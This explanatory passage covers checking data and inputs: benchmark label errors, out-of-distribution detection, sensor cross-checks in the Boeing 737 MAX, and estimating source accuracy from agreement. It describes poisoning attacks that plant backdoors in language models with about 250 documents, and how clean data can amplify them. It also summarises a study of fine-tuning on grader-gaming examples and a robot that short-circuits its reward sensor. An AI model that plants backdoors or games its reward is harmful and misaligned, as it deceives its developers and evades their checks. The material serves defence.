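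Some of the most common errors are missing labels. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), Penquitt, Klees and colleagues relabelled four datasets in which people had drawn boxes around objects such as cars and pedestrians. In COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the number of missing boxes equalled 44 percent of the original total, while only 0.7 percent of the original boxes had the wrong class. Many of the missing objects were small. Counting only larger objects that annotators clearly agreed on reduced the number of missing boxes from 16,219 to 2,685.

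Penquitt and colleagues also tested three published methods for finding label errors, which earlier work had mostly evaluated on artificial errors. On COCO, none exceeded 35 percent precision or 33 percent recall. A simpler method reached 38 percent precision and 51 percent recall. It takes the objects that a detection model predicts but the labels omit, and ranks them by the model's confidence.

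Audits of tests for language models have found higher error rates:

- Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, examined two tests of turning questions into database queries. They found errors in 52.8 percent of one and 62.8 percent of the other.
- *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, cites a July 2025 finding by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30 percent of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.
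- OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing ones that its o3 model did not consistently solve. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that at least 59.4 percent of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16 percent of the whole set.

OpenAI's selection worked because a wrong answer key makes an easy problem look hard. The same happens in training data. *RREDCoT* (2026) describes a set of mathematics problems in which some questions looked trivial but were marked "Hard" and had no worked solution. Almost all of these had wrong answers. A developer who trains only on the hardest questions may therefore end up with a higher share of wrong answers.

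Removing every question a model fails to solve can also remove difficult questions whose answer keys are correct. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which presents a model for science and mathematics, used another model to attempt every training question and compared its answers with the key. One attempt confirmed about 80 percent of the keys, and four more attempts at the remaining questions confirmed another 8 percent. The last 12 percent contains both wrong keys and correct keys to questions that were too difficult for the model. A wrong key could also pass if the model made the same mistake in any of its five attempts.

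### Planted documents

Planting examples in training data is called poisoning. The aim is often a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so the model seems normal.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each poisoned document contained a piece of ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents,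 but not with 100.

For the smallest model, 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens (words and word fragments). For the largest, they made up 0.00016 percent. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 percent, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Few attackers could place that many, but one person could publish 250. If the number needed stays fixed, collecting more data makes an attack easier because there are more places to plant the documents.

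It also makes the documents harder to find. Suppose the largest model's training data consisted of 260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each. A random sample of 100,000 would have a 9 percent chance of containing any of the 250 planted documents. If a screen caught all 250 but also flagged one in every 10,000 sound documents, it would raise about 26,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

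The result also held for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded, even when Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But they tested only simple behaviours and did not check whether backdoors from the initial training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

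### When clean data strengthens the poison

A filter could easily find documents full of gibberish, but the planted examples in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) look harmless and have little effect on their own. The researchers told a language model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German, and a copy of the original model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists made for other users without the German instruction. A copy fine-tuned on the combined set answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for just as long on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German.

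Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples help the model work out what the German goes with. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, and training tends to link German to the task. The clean examples show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Their simplified model gives the share of the behaviour that the trigger brings out as

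L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with p = 5,000, L is 3 percent without clean data. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises it to 76 percent, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3 percent. In the experiment, too, replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers.

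The effect also occurred with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of an assistant gaming the grading of small tasks, where every prompt asked it only to pass the grading. The model then gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7 percent of the time under the same prompt, compared with 4.3 percent before fine-tuning. The rate rose to 15.7 percent when clean examples made up 80 percent of the data.

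These experiments used small fine-tuned language models, so the size of the effect in the largest systems is unknown. They still show that testing a suspect dataset by itself can give a false sense of safety. A developer also needs to test a model trained on the full mixture, but that test can still miss a backdoor if nobody knows the trigger.

### Who can add data

Screening works best on errors that conflict with the rest of the data. Someone still has to judge whether each flagged example is wrong, and passing the screen is weak evidence that no one has deliberately attacked the data. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) showed that training data can pass a content screen and still misalign a model.

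Developers therefore also need to control who can supply data. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, and note that attackers might infiltrate the outside contractors who often provide fine-tuning data. If a few hundred examples are enough, one poorly guarded supplier can compromise an otherwise clean dataset. Developers can keep a record, preferably signed, of who supplied each example. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, they can then remove everything it provided and retrain the model without working out which examples were poisoned, although the record cannot show that any given example is harmless.

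## Flag inputs unlike anything the system was trained on

Even a model trained on clean data can receive inputs that its training did not cover. A classifier trained on photographs of dogs and foxes has to divide its probability between "dog" and "fox", even when the photograph shows an aeroplane. It may also be very confident in its answer. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91 percent (*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*).

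An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source or population than the training data. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag such inputs before anyone relies on the model's answer. Researchers call them "near" if they resemble the training data and "far" if they clearly differ from it. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025), a disease missing from the training images is near, while a different type of medical image is far.

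### Three scores

A detector scores each input and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. The table shows three common scores, written so that a higher number means a less familiar input x.

| Score | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 1 − max p(class given x) | Is the model unsure which known class to choose? |
| Mahalanobis distance | smallest value, over all classes, of (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ) | Are the input's features far from those of every known class? |
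| Likelihood | −log p(x) | Is the input improbable under a model of the training data? |

The classifier computes a raw score for each class, takes the exponential of each score, and divides each exponential by their sum to get the class probabilities. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 for "dog", "fox" and "wolf" give "dog" a probability of 94 percent, so the detector's score, which is one minus the highest probability, is only 0.06. Raw scores of −6, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities, although every class scored much lower. A variant called the energy score reflects this difference because it is minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. It is −4.1 in the first case and 5.9 in the second.

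The Mahalanobis distance uses the features f, a list of numbers that the network computes from the input just before choosing a class. The average features of a class are μ, and the matrix Σ describes how much features vary within a class and how they vary together. For example, if two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, an input that differs from the class average by 2 on both has a squared distance of (2 / 2)² + (2 / 0.5)² = 17. The second feature contributes 16 of the 17 because it rarely varies that much.

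The likelihood score needs a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training inputs themselves and can often produce new examples like them.

### Setting the threshold

Developers often choose a threshold that accepts about 95 percent of familiar inputs and wrongly flags the rest. To set it, they can score 1,000 familiar inputs that the model did not train on, sort the scores and put the threshold just above the 950th lowest. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that still pass at this threshold, so a detector with an FPR95 of 30 percent catches 70 percent of unfamiliar inputs.

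AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If four familiar inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3.5 and 5, the unfamiliar input scores higher in seven of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

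A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unfamiliar inputs at the threshold a developer uses. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (2026), a detector for unfamiliar microscope slides had an AUROC of 0.94 on one set of uterine cancer slides. But its FPR95 was 38 percent, meaning it missed 38 percent of those slides at the threshold that accepts 95 percent of familiar ones. If 100 of 10,000 slides were of this kind, the detector would flag 62 of them along with 495 familiar slides, a precision of 11 percent. *Transferable Low-Rank Convolutional Bases for Onboarding Unseen Medical Imaging Modalities* (2026) therefore judges detectors of new scan types mainly by how many they catch at the 95 percent threshold.

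### The house numbers

Likelihood has a serious flaw, although it once seemed the most natural of these scores because it directly measures how well an input fits the training distribution. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a generative model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the kind of photographs it had trained on.

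The researchers measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and house numbers 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 colour values, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The same effect appeared in two other types of generative model and with several other pairs of datasets. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

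An untypical input can have a high likelihood. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet almost every real sequence has about 600 heads. A detector that flags only unlikely sequences would never flag 1,000 heads in a row. For a simplified version of their model, Nalisnick and colleagues explained the gap in likelihood between the two datasets by the datasets' averages and variances and the shape of the learned distribution.

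### Do these scores answer the right question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of score. A user wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, but the usual scores measure whether the model is unsure of the class or whether the features are unusual. A network trained to tell cars from trucks doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog from a truck, so it may confidently label a dog "truck".

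In one experiment, researchers trained a network to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 percent accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and using Mahalanobis distance to flag the dogs as unfamiliar was barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.537.

Across 14 image models, the highest class probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5 percent, so about two thirds of the unfamiliar images passed. ImageNet was the familiar data, and three other collections were the unfamiliar data. The largest model let through 45 to 56 percent, depending on the collection. A language model with 96 percent accuracy at judging how two sentences relate also let through about 95 percent of sentence pairs from a dataset based on image captions, and 83 to 88 percent of pairs from a dataset based on Wikipedia.

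Familiar inputs can also produce uncertain predictions. If a photograph shows both a desk and a laptop, a classifier may divide its probability between two correct labels. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of only about 0.6 for distinguishing such ImageNet photographs from unfamiliar ones.

To find out how much a better score could help, the researchers trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. On a difficult set of unfamiliar images, its AUROC stayed below 0.95 even with the largest model's features, which suggests that the features lacked some of the information needed. Ordinary detectors did even worse, partly because most features are irrelevant to the task. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing them required examples of the unfamiliar images,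 and features chosen for one collection made detection worse on others.

Likelihood has a different limitation. To judge whether an input is unfamiliar, a detector needs the ratio

p(x given unfamiliar) / p(x given familiar)

and a model of the training data supplies only the lower half. Suppose a working sensor's readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while a faulty sensor reads 2 units too high. A reading of −3 is less likely in normal data than a reading of 2, so a likelihood score would treat −3 as more suspicious. Yet a working sensor produces readings near −3 about 3,000 times as often as the faulty one does. The faulty sensor produces readings near 2 about seven times as often as the working one.

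### Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs

Developers could train the detector on some unfamiliar inputs, but these may not resemble the ones it later receives. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards, porcupines and "anything else", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It classified bottles and cans correctly but had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to the named classes. Another method, outlier exposure, trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most tests with new classes, but it reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered or differently sourced images of the classes it was trained to recognise.

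In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) measured how much of the reported benefit carries over to new kinds of unfamiliar data. Researchers usually fit a detector on some images from an unfamiliar dataset and test it on other images from the same dataset. Lee and Kang instead tested theirs on a dataset left out of the fitting. The table gives the AUROC for their linear detector and for a score that uses no unfamiliar data.

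| Familiar data | Fitted detector, usual test | Fitted detector, new dataset | Score with no fitting on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.891 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 0.747 | 0.808 |

On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the fitted detector did worse than the simple score on new kinds of data. Most of its apparent gain came from learning to recognise particular datasets. Using unfamiliar data to choose a single setting did not cause this problem, provided the researchers chose it on a separate validation dataset.

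Some poor results do have simpler causes. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) investigated a detector with an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, although the model had trained on them. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. He describes his work as complementary to Li and colleagues' objection, and his wider results support that objection. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier that had seen examples of the unfamiliar inputs reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it.

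### When detection is possible in theory

Learnability theory studies whether any method can guarantee good results with enough training data. Some errors are unavoidable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can be identical. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves several impossibility results but notes that some of their conditions may not hold in practice.

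Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that reliable detection can be impossible to guarantee even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. A training set always has gaps between its examples, and there is no way to tell from the data alone whether a new input in a gap is familiar. If 10 percent of inputs are unfamiliar, any detection method will in some situation misjudge at least 9 percent of all inputs, compared with 10 percent for a method that never raises an alarm.

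Extra assumptions make detection possible. If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance from every familiar one, a detector can accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag everything else. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms will become rarer as the training set grows. A guarantee is also possible if the two kinds of input do not overlap and there is a known limit on how abruptly the density of one of them changes. To know in advance how many training examples are enough, the developer also needs a limit on how widely the familiar inputs can spread.

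These results fit the difference between near and far inputs. The distance assumption probably holds for a brain scan and a holiday photograph, but it may not hold for a healthy scan and one with a very small tumour.

### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would be bad at finding wrong ones. In the table below, an input is right if it matches the world.

| | Right | Wrong |
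|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | A thermometer shows 21 degrees in a room that is at 21 degrees. | A thermometer stuck at 21 degrees shows 21 in a room that is at 12. |
| **Unfamiliar** | A river gauge correctly reports the highest flood on record. | A camera with a cracked lens sends a picture covered in streaks. |

The detector looks for unfamiliar inputs (the bottom row), but someone checking for errors needs to find incorrect ones (the right-hand column). It will miss the stuck thermometer because 21 degrees is a normal reading. It will flag the flood report because the training data contains nothing like it, much as a chatbot may reject true news about events after its training.

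Suppose a weather station sends 10,000 readings, of which 100 are wrong. Of the wrong readings, 80 came from a stuck sensor and look normal, while the other 20 look strange. Another 100 readings correctly record a storm more violent than any in the training data. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs flags the 20 strange errors and the 100 storm readings. As a check for errors, it has a precision of 17 percent and a recall of 20 percent. A better score or threshold can't fix this, because the detector already finds every unfamiliar input and flags nothing else.

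A model can also give a wrong answer about an input that is familiar and correct, such as mistaking an ordinary fox for a dog. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting such mistakes as a separate problem from detecting unfamiliar inputs. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs were generally worse at detecting wrong answers.

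### When to use it

Out-of-distribution detection is most useful when the model cannot produce a meaningful result from an unfamiliar input, even if the input is accurate. A brain-tumour classifier cannot interpret a chest X-ray, even a perfect one, and a badly damaged image may not contain enough information for any diagnosis. Inputs this different from the training data are also the easiest to detect. On the most unusual slides in the pathology study, the detector's FPR95 was only 0.11 percent.

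*A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) describes such a check for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain. In a test with 50 MRI images and 50 others, including photographs and X-rays, the check caught all 50 of the others and wrongly rejected one MRI image, for an accuracy of 99 percent. With only 50 foreign images in the test, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. The test did not include damaged MRI images or computed tomography (CT) scans of the brain, which would probably be harder to tell from sound MRI scans.

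A developer should first list the unfamiliar inputs it expects, such as scans of the wrong body part or blurred images. If the list is fairly complete, a classifier trained to recognise those inputs may work better than a general score. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) advises training on unfamiliar data only in this situation. The developer should then test the detector on images from hospitals or datasets not used to fit it, and measure how many it catches at the chosen threshold.

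The test needs repeating whenever the model changes, even if the new version is more accurate. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 56 image models with the same architecture but different training, and found that a model's accuracy was an unreliable guide to how well it detected unfamiliar images. The model's confidence cannot replace the test, because calibration often gets worse when conditions change.

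The method is much less useful when unfamiliar inputs differ only subtly from the training data. *MOOD* (2026) tested 15 detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. Even the detector with the highest average AUROC scored close to 0.5 on some tasks, which is almost no better than chance. On those tasks, a classifier trained on examples of the unfamiliar materials also failed to separate them from the familiar ones.

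## Compare sources that can fail independently

A thermometer stuck at 21 degrees passes a range check and looks normal to a detector of unfamiliar inputs. A second thermometer in the same room can expose the fault, unless the fault affects both. Engineers call this use of extra sensors or sources redundancy. It helps only if something compares the readings. The Boeing 737 MAX had redundant sensors, but the software that needed to compare their readings did not do so.

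### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. When the aircraft approaches a stall, these engines make the control column feel lighter than US regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). During manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down if the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, gets too high. The aircraft has a vane on each side of its nose to measure this angle, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one.

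On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX because of recurring faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, an earlier repair had miscalibrated the replacement by 21 degrees, and nobody noticed when installing it. On the next flight, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser. They landed safely but did not report the stall warning that had continued throughout the flight, or that they had switched off the motor.

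The next morning the same aircraft left Jakarta as Lion Air Flight 610. The two sensors already differed by about 21 degrees on the runway, and at one point in flight the left one read 18 degrees and the right one −3. In the last six and a half minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain kept countering it with the electric trim switches, but soon after he handed control to the first officer, the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

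An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarises the investigation. The left sensor failed seconds after take-off, while the first officer's displays on the right remained correct. MCAS then commanded the nose down four times. Ethiopian investigators named MCAS and its wrong input as the probable cause, but US and French investigators thought the pilots' actions had also contributed. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), congressional staff blamed Boeing's design, its assumptions about how pilots would respond, and poor oversight by the regulator.

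Boeing intended every 737 MAX to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but this "AOA DISAGREE" alert worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. The alert was not available on the Lion Air aircraft, so the pilots on the flight before the crash could not report it to the mechanics. KNKT found that only the maintenance procedure for that alert would have fixed the problem.

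### The redesign

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software. FAA (2020) describes four changes that limit the harm from a wrong sensor reading:

- MCAS compares both sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight.
- MCAS can give only one nose-down command each time the angle of attack becomes too high. Previously, it could give another one five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch.
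- MCAS has limited authority. One command can move the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees, and the total movement must leave the pilots able to control the aircraft with the control column alone.
- The AOA DISAGREE alert works on every 737 MAX. It appears when the readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds.

The threshold of 5.5 degrees allows for the sensors' normal tolerances and for brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. When the two readings differ by less than this, MCAS uses the median of the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result. Suppose the left sensor reads a steady 2 degrees while the right one swings between −1 and 5, and the previous result was 2. The median is 2 every time, so the swings have no effect. This method does not remove a constant error. If one sensor always reads 4 degrees too high, the result can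 be up to 4 degrees too high.

The comparison matters most for faults that the aircraft's electronics don't detect. A bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor produces a wrong reading that the electronics still mark as valid, and only the comparison can reveal it. The electronics do detect a broken circuit, and they stop marking that sensor's reading as valid. MCAS then continues with the other sensor alone. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because the other limits would still apply.

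Disabling MCAS is a reasonable response because tests showed that the aircraft's behaviour in a stall meets the regulations without it. The software therefore does not need to identify which sensor is wrong. A system that cannot operate without the measurement needs another fallback.

### Divide the disagreement by its expected size

Whether a difference is suspicious depends on how much two sound sources normally differ. A general test divides the difference between the readings by its expected spread:

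z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the readings, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of their errors. The formula assumes that the errors are independent and average zero.

If each angle-of-attack sensor has a typical error of 1 degree, an illustrative figure, the difference between two sensors has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 degrees. The 21-degree difference on Flight 610 is about 15 standard deviations, the MCAS threshold of 5.5 degrees is 3.9, and the alert threshold of 10 degrees is 7.1. If the errors follow a bell curve, two working sensors will differ by more than 5.5 degrees in about one comparison in 10,000. A computer that compares them many times a second would still raise frequent false alarms, which is one reason to require the difference to last for some time.

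The readings must also describe the same quantity at the same moment. The first officer of Flight 610 asked an air traffic controller for the aircraft's speed, and the controller replied 322 knots. That was ground speed, while the two cockpit displays showed airspeeds of 306 and 318 knots. Wind alone could explain such differences, so the crew could not use the controller's figure to tell which display was right.

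### Two sources reveal a fault, three can locate it

If one sensor reads 18 degrees and the other reads −3, at least one must be wrong, but the readings do not show which. If a third sensor reads −2, the one reading 18 is most likely faulty, and the system can carry on with the other two.

Trusting the majority of three sensors fails if two develop the same fault. On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at similar angles after take-off from Bilbao. The flight computers rejected the third vane, which was working, because it disagreed with the other two, and they pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots stopped the descent.

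Knowledge of how a working sensor should behave can take the place of a third sensor. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes a new system that still has only two angle-of-attack (AOA) vanes but checks each one with five software monitors. For example, a working vane should briefly swing to a high angle as the aircraft lifts off, then return to near zero as the aircraft gains speed. A bird strike can leave a vane at a very high angle and cut off the current that keeps it free of ice. If a vane fails a check, the system blocks its data or substitutes a default value, and an "AOA FAIL" alert shows the pilots which vane is at fault.

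Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records for sensor failures and concluded that the monitors would have caught every failure the search found. This suggests that the monitors have high recall, but the search could have missed some failures that nobody recognised, and Boeing did not give a false alarm rate.

*FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA certified the first model with this system, the 737 MAX 10, on 20 October 2026. *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (FAA, 2025) explains the law that will require this system or an equivalent on newly built aircraft of every 737 MAX model from October 2027, and on those already in service by October 2029.

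### Compare a reading with a prediction

A single sensor can also be compared with a prediction based on its own earlier readings. The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, does this in four steps:

1. It predicts the current value from the previous estimate and a model of how the quantity changes. It also calculates P, the variance of the error in this prediction.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the new reading. Engineers call the difference the innovation.
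3. It divides the innovation by its expected standard deviation, √(P + R), where R is the variance of the sensor's error. If the result is too large, it rejects the reading.
4. Otherwise, it moves the estimate towards the reading by the fraction P / (P + R) of the innovation.

The innovation test, which can reject a reading in step 3, is an optional addition to the basic filter. Engineers can apply it to several sensors at once using the Mahalanobis distance described earlier.

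Suppose the filter predicts an angle of 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1. The innovation then has an expected standard deviation of √(0.25 + 1), or 1.12 degrees. A reading of 4.5 is only 1.3 standard deviations from the prediction, so the filter accepts it and moves the estimate by a fifth of the difference, to 3.3. A reading of 24 is almost 19 standard deviations away, so the filter rejects it.

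This test can miss a slow drift. Suppose the true angle stays the same, but the sensor's error grows by 0.1 degrees with every reading. The estimate follows the drift, so apart from random scatter the innovation never exceeds 0.5 degrees, which is less than half a standard deviation. After 200 readings, the estimate is wrong by almost 20 degrees. The test misses this error because the prediction comes from the same sensor's earlier readings and so is not an independent source.

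Averaging the innovations can reveal such a drift. If the sensor and the model are sound, the innovations average zero, and the average of 50 has a standard deviation of 0.16 degrees. A steady innovation of 0.5 degrees would put that average about three standard deviations from zero. However, a real, gradual change that the model did not predict would look the same. A second sensor would distinguish the two cases, because a real change would affect both sensors.

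### What independence is worth

Suppose three sources each answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong with probability 0.1³ = 0.001, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027. The majority is therefore wrong 2.8 percent of the time. If all three copy one original, they always agree and are wrong 10 percent of the time, just like a single source.

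Partial copying also removes much of the benefit.

| How often the sources all copy one original | Wrong majority, three sources | Wrong majority, five sources |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| On a fifth of the questions | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Always | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, adding more sources of the same kind cannot bring the error rate below 2 percent, because the original is wrong on a tenth of the questions where every source copies its answer.

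Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if the sources are independent. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand and each source is right 90 percent of the time, three independent "yes" answers make "yes" 99.9 percent probable, while three copies of one "yes" answer make it only 90 percent probable. A language model that reads three web pages based on the same press release has the evidence of one source, whether or not it detects the copying.

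It is easy to overlook that one source depends on another. When the two cockpit displays on Flight 610 disagreed, the first officer asked a controller to confirm the aircraft's altitude. The controller read 900 feet from a radar screen, but these screens normally show the altitude sent by the aircraft's own transponder, so the answer could have repeated an error in the aircraft's instruments. The FAA later approved a change to the pilots' checklist to ensure they select the transponder with reliable altitude data.

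An engineer can check whether sources are independent by listing what they share, such as a power supply, a manufacturer, a repair shop, software or training data. Two different brands of sensor may freeze in the same weather, and two language models may have learned the same false claim from the same website.

### Estimate accuracy from agreement alone

An engineer who knows how accurate each source is can give the better ones more weight. Often there are no known right answers to check the sources against, but if the sources are independent, the engineer can estimate their accuracy from how often they agree with each other.

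Suppose sources A, B and C answer many yes-or-no questions, and each is equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is correct. A source's skill is twice its accuracy minus one, so guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. If two sources err independently, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their skills.

| Pair | Agreement rate | Product of skills |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
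| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of A's skill: 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. A's skill is therefore 0.8, so its accuracy is 90 percent. The same calculation gives accuracies of 80 percent for B and 70 percent for C. Two sources would not be enough, because one agreement rate cannot determine two accuracies.

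Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a more general method for cases such as several doctors assessing the same patients. It allows any number of sources and possible answers, and it estimates how often each source confuses one answer with another. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Start with the majority's answer to each question.
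2. Estimate each source's error rates by comparing its answers with the current ones.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the more accurate sources.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

For yes-or-no questions like those above, the right weight for a source with accuracy a is log(a / (1 − a)). A source that is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that is right 70 percent of the time gets 0.85, so the better source outweighs two of the weaker ones combined.

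Copying can make these estimates badly wrong. Suppose A is right 90 percent of the time, B is right 80 percent of the time, and C copies B. B and C agree on everything, and each agrees with A 74 percent of the time. The calculation then estimates the accuracy of B and C at 100 percent and that of A at 74 percent.

Shared difficulty has a similar effect. If fog makes several people mistake a fox for a dog, their agreement looks like accuracy. The calculation also cannot distinguish three sources that are right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time from three that are wrong at those same rates, because both groups produce the same agreement rates. It therefore relies on the assumption that most sources do better than guessing. Checking even a small sample of answers against the truth would test that assumption.

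Truth discovery applies the same idea to conflicting facts from many sources, such as websites that list different authors for a book. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Équille and Srivastava used shared mistakes to detect copying. Independent sources often agree on a correct value because it is correct, but they rarely make the same mistake. If two independent sources are each wrong 10 percent of the time and choose evenly among 100 wrong values, they will give the same wrong value about once in 10,000 questions. Several identical mistakes are therefore strong evidence of copying. Copies that contain no mistakes are harder to detect, but they do less harm.

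### When the reward is wrong

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent learns to choose actions that bring it more reward, a number meant to measure how well it is doing. Like any other input, the reward can be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. An ordinary learning agent would learn to stay in the shower.

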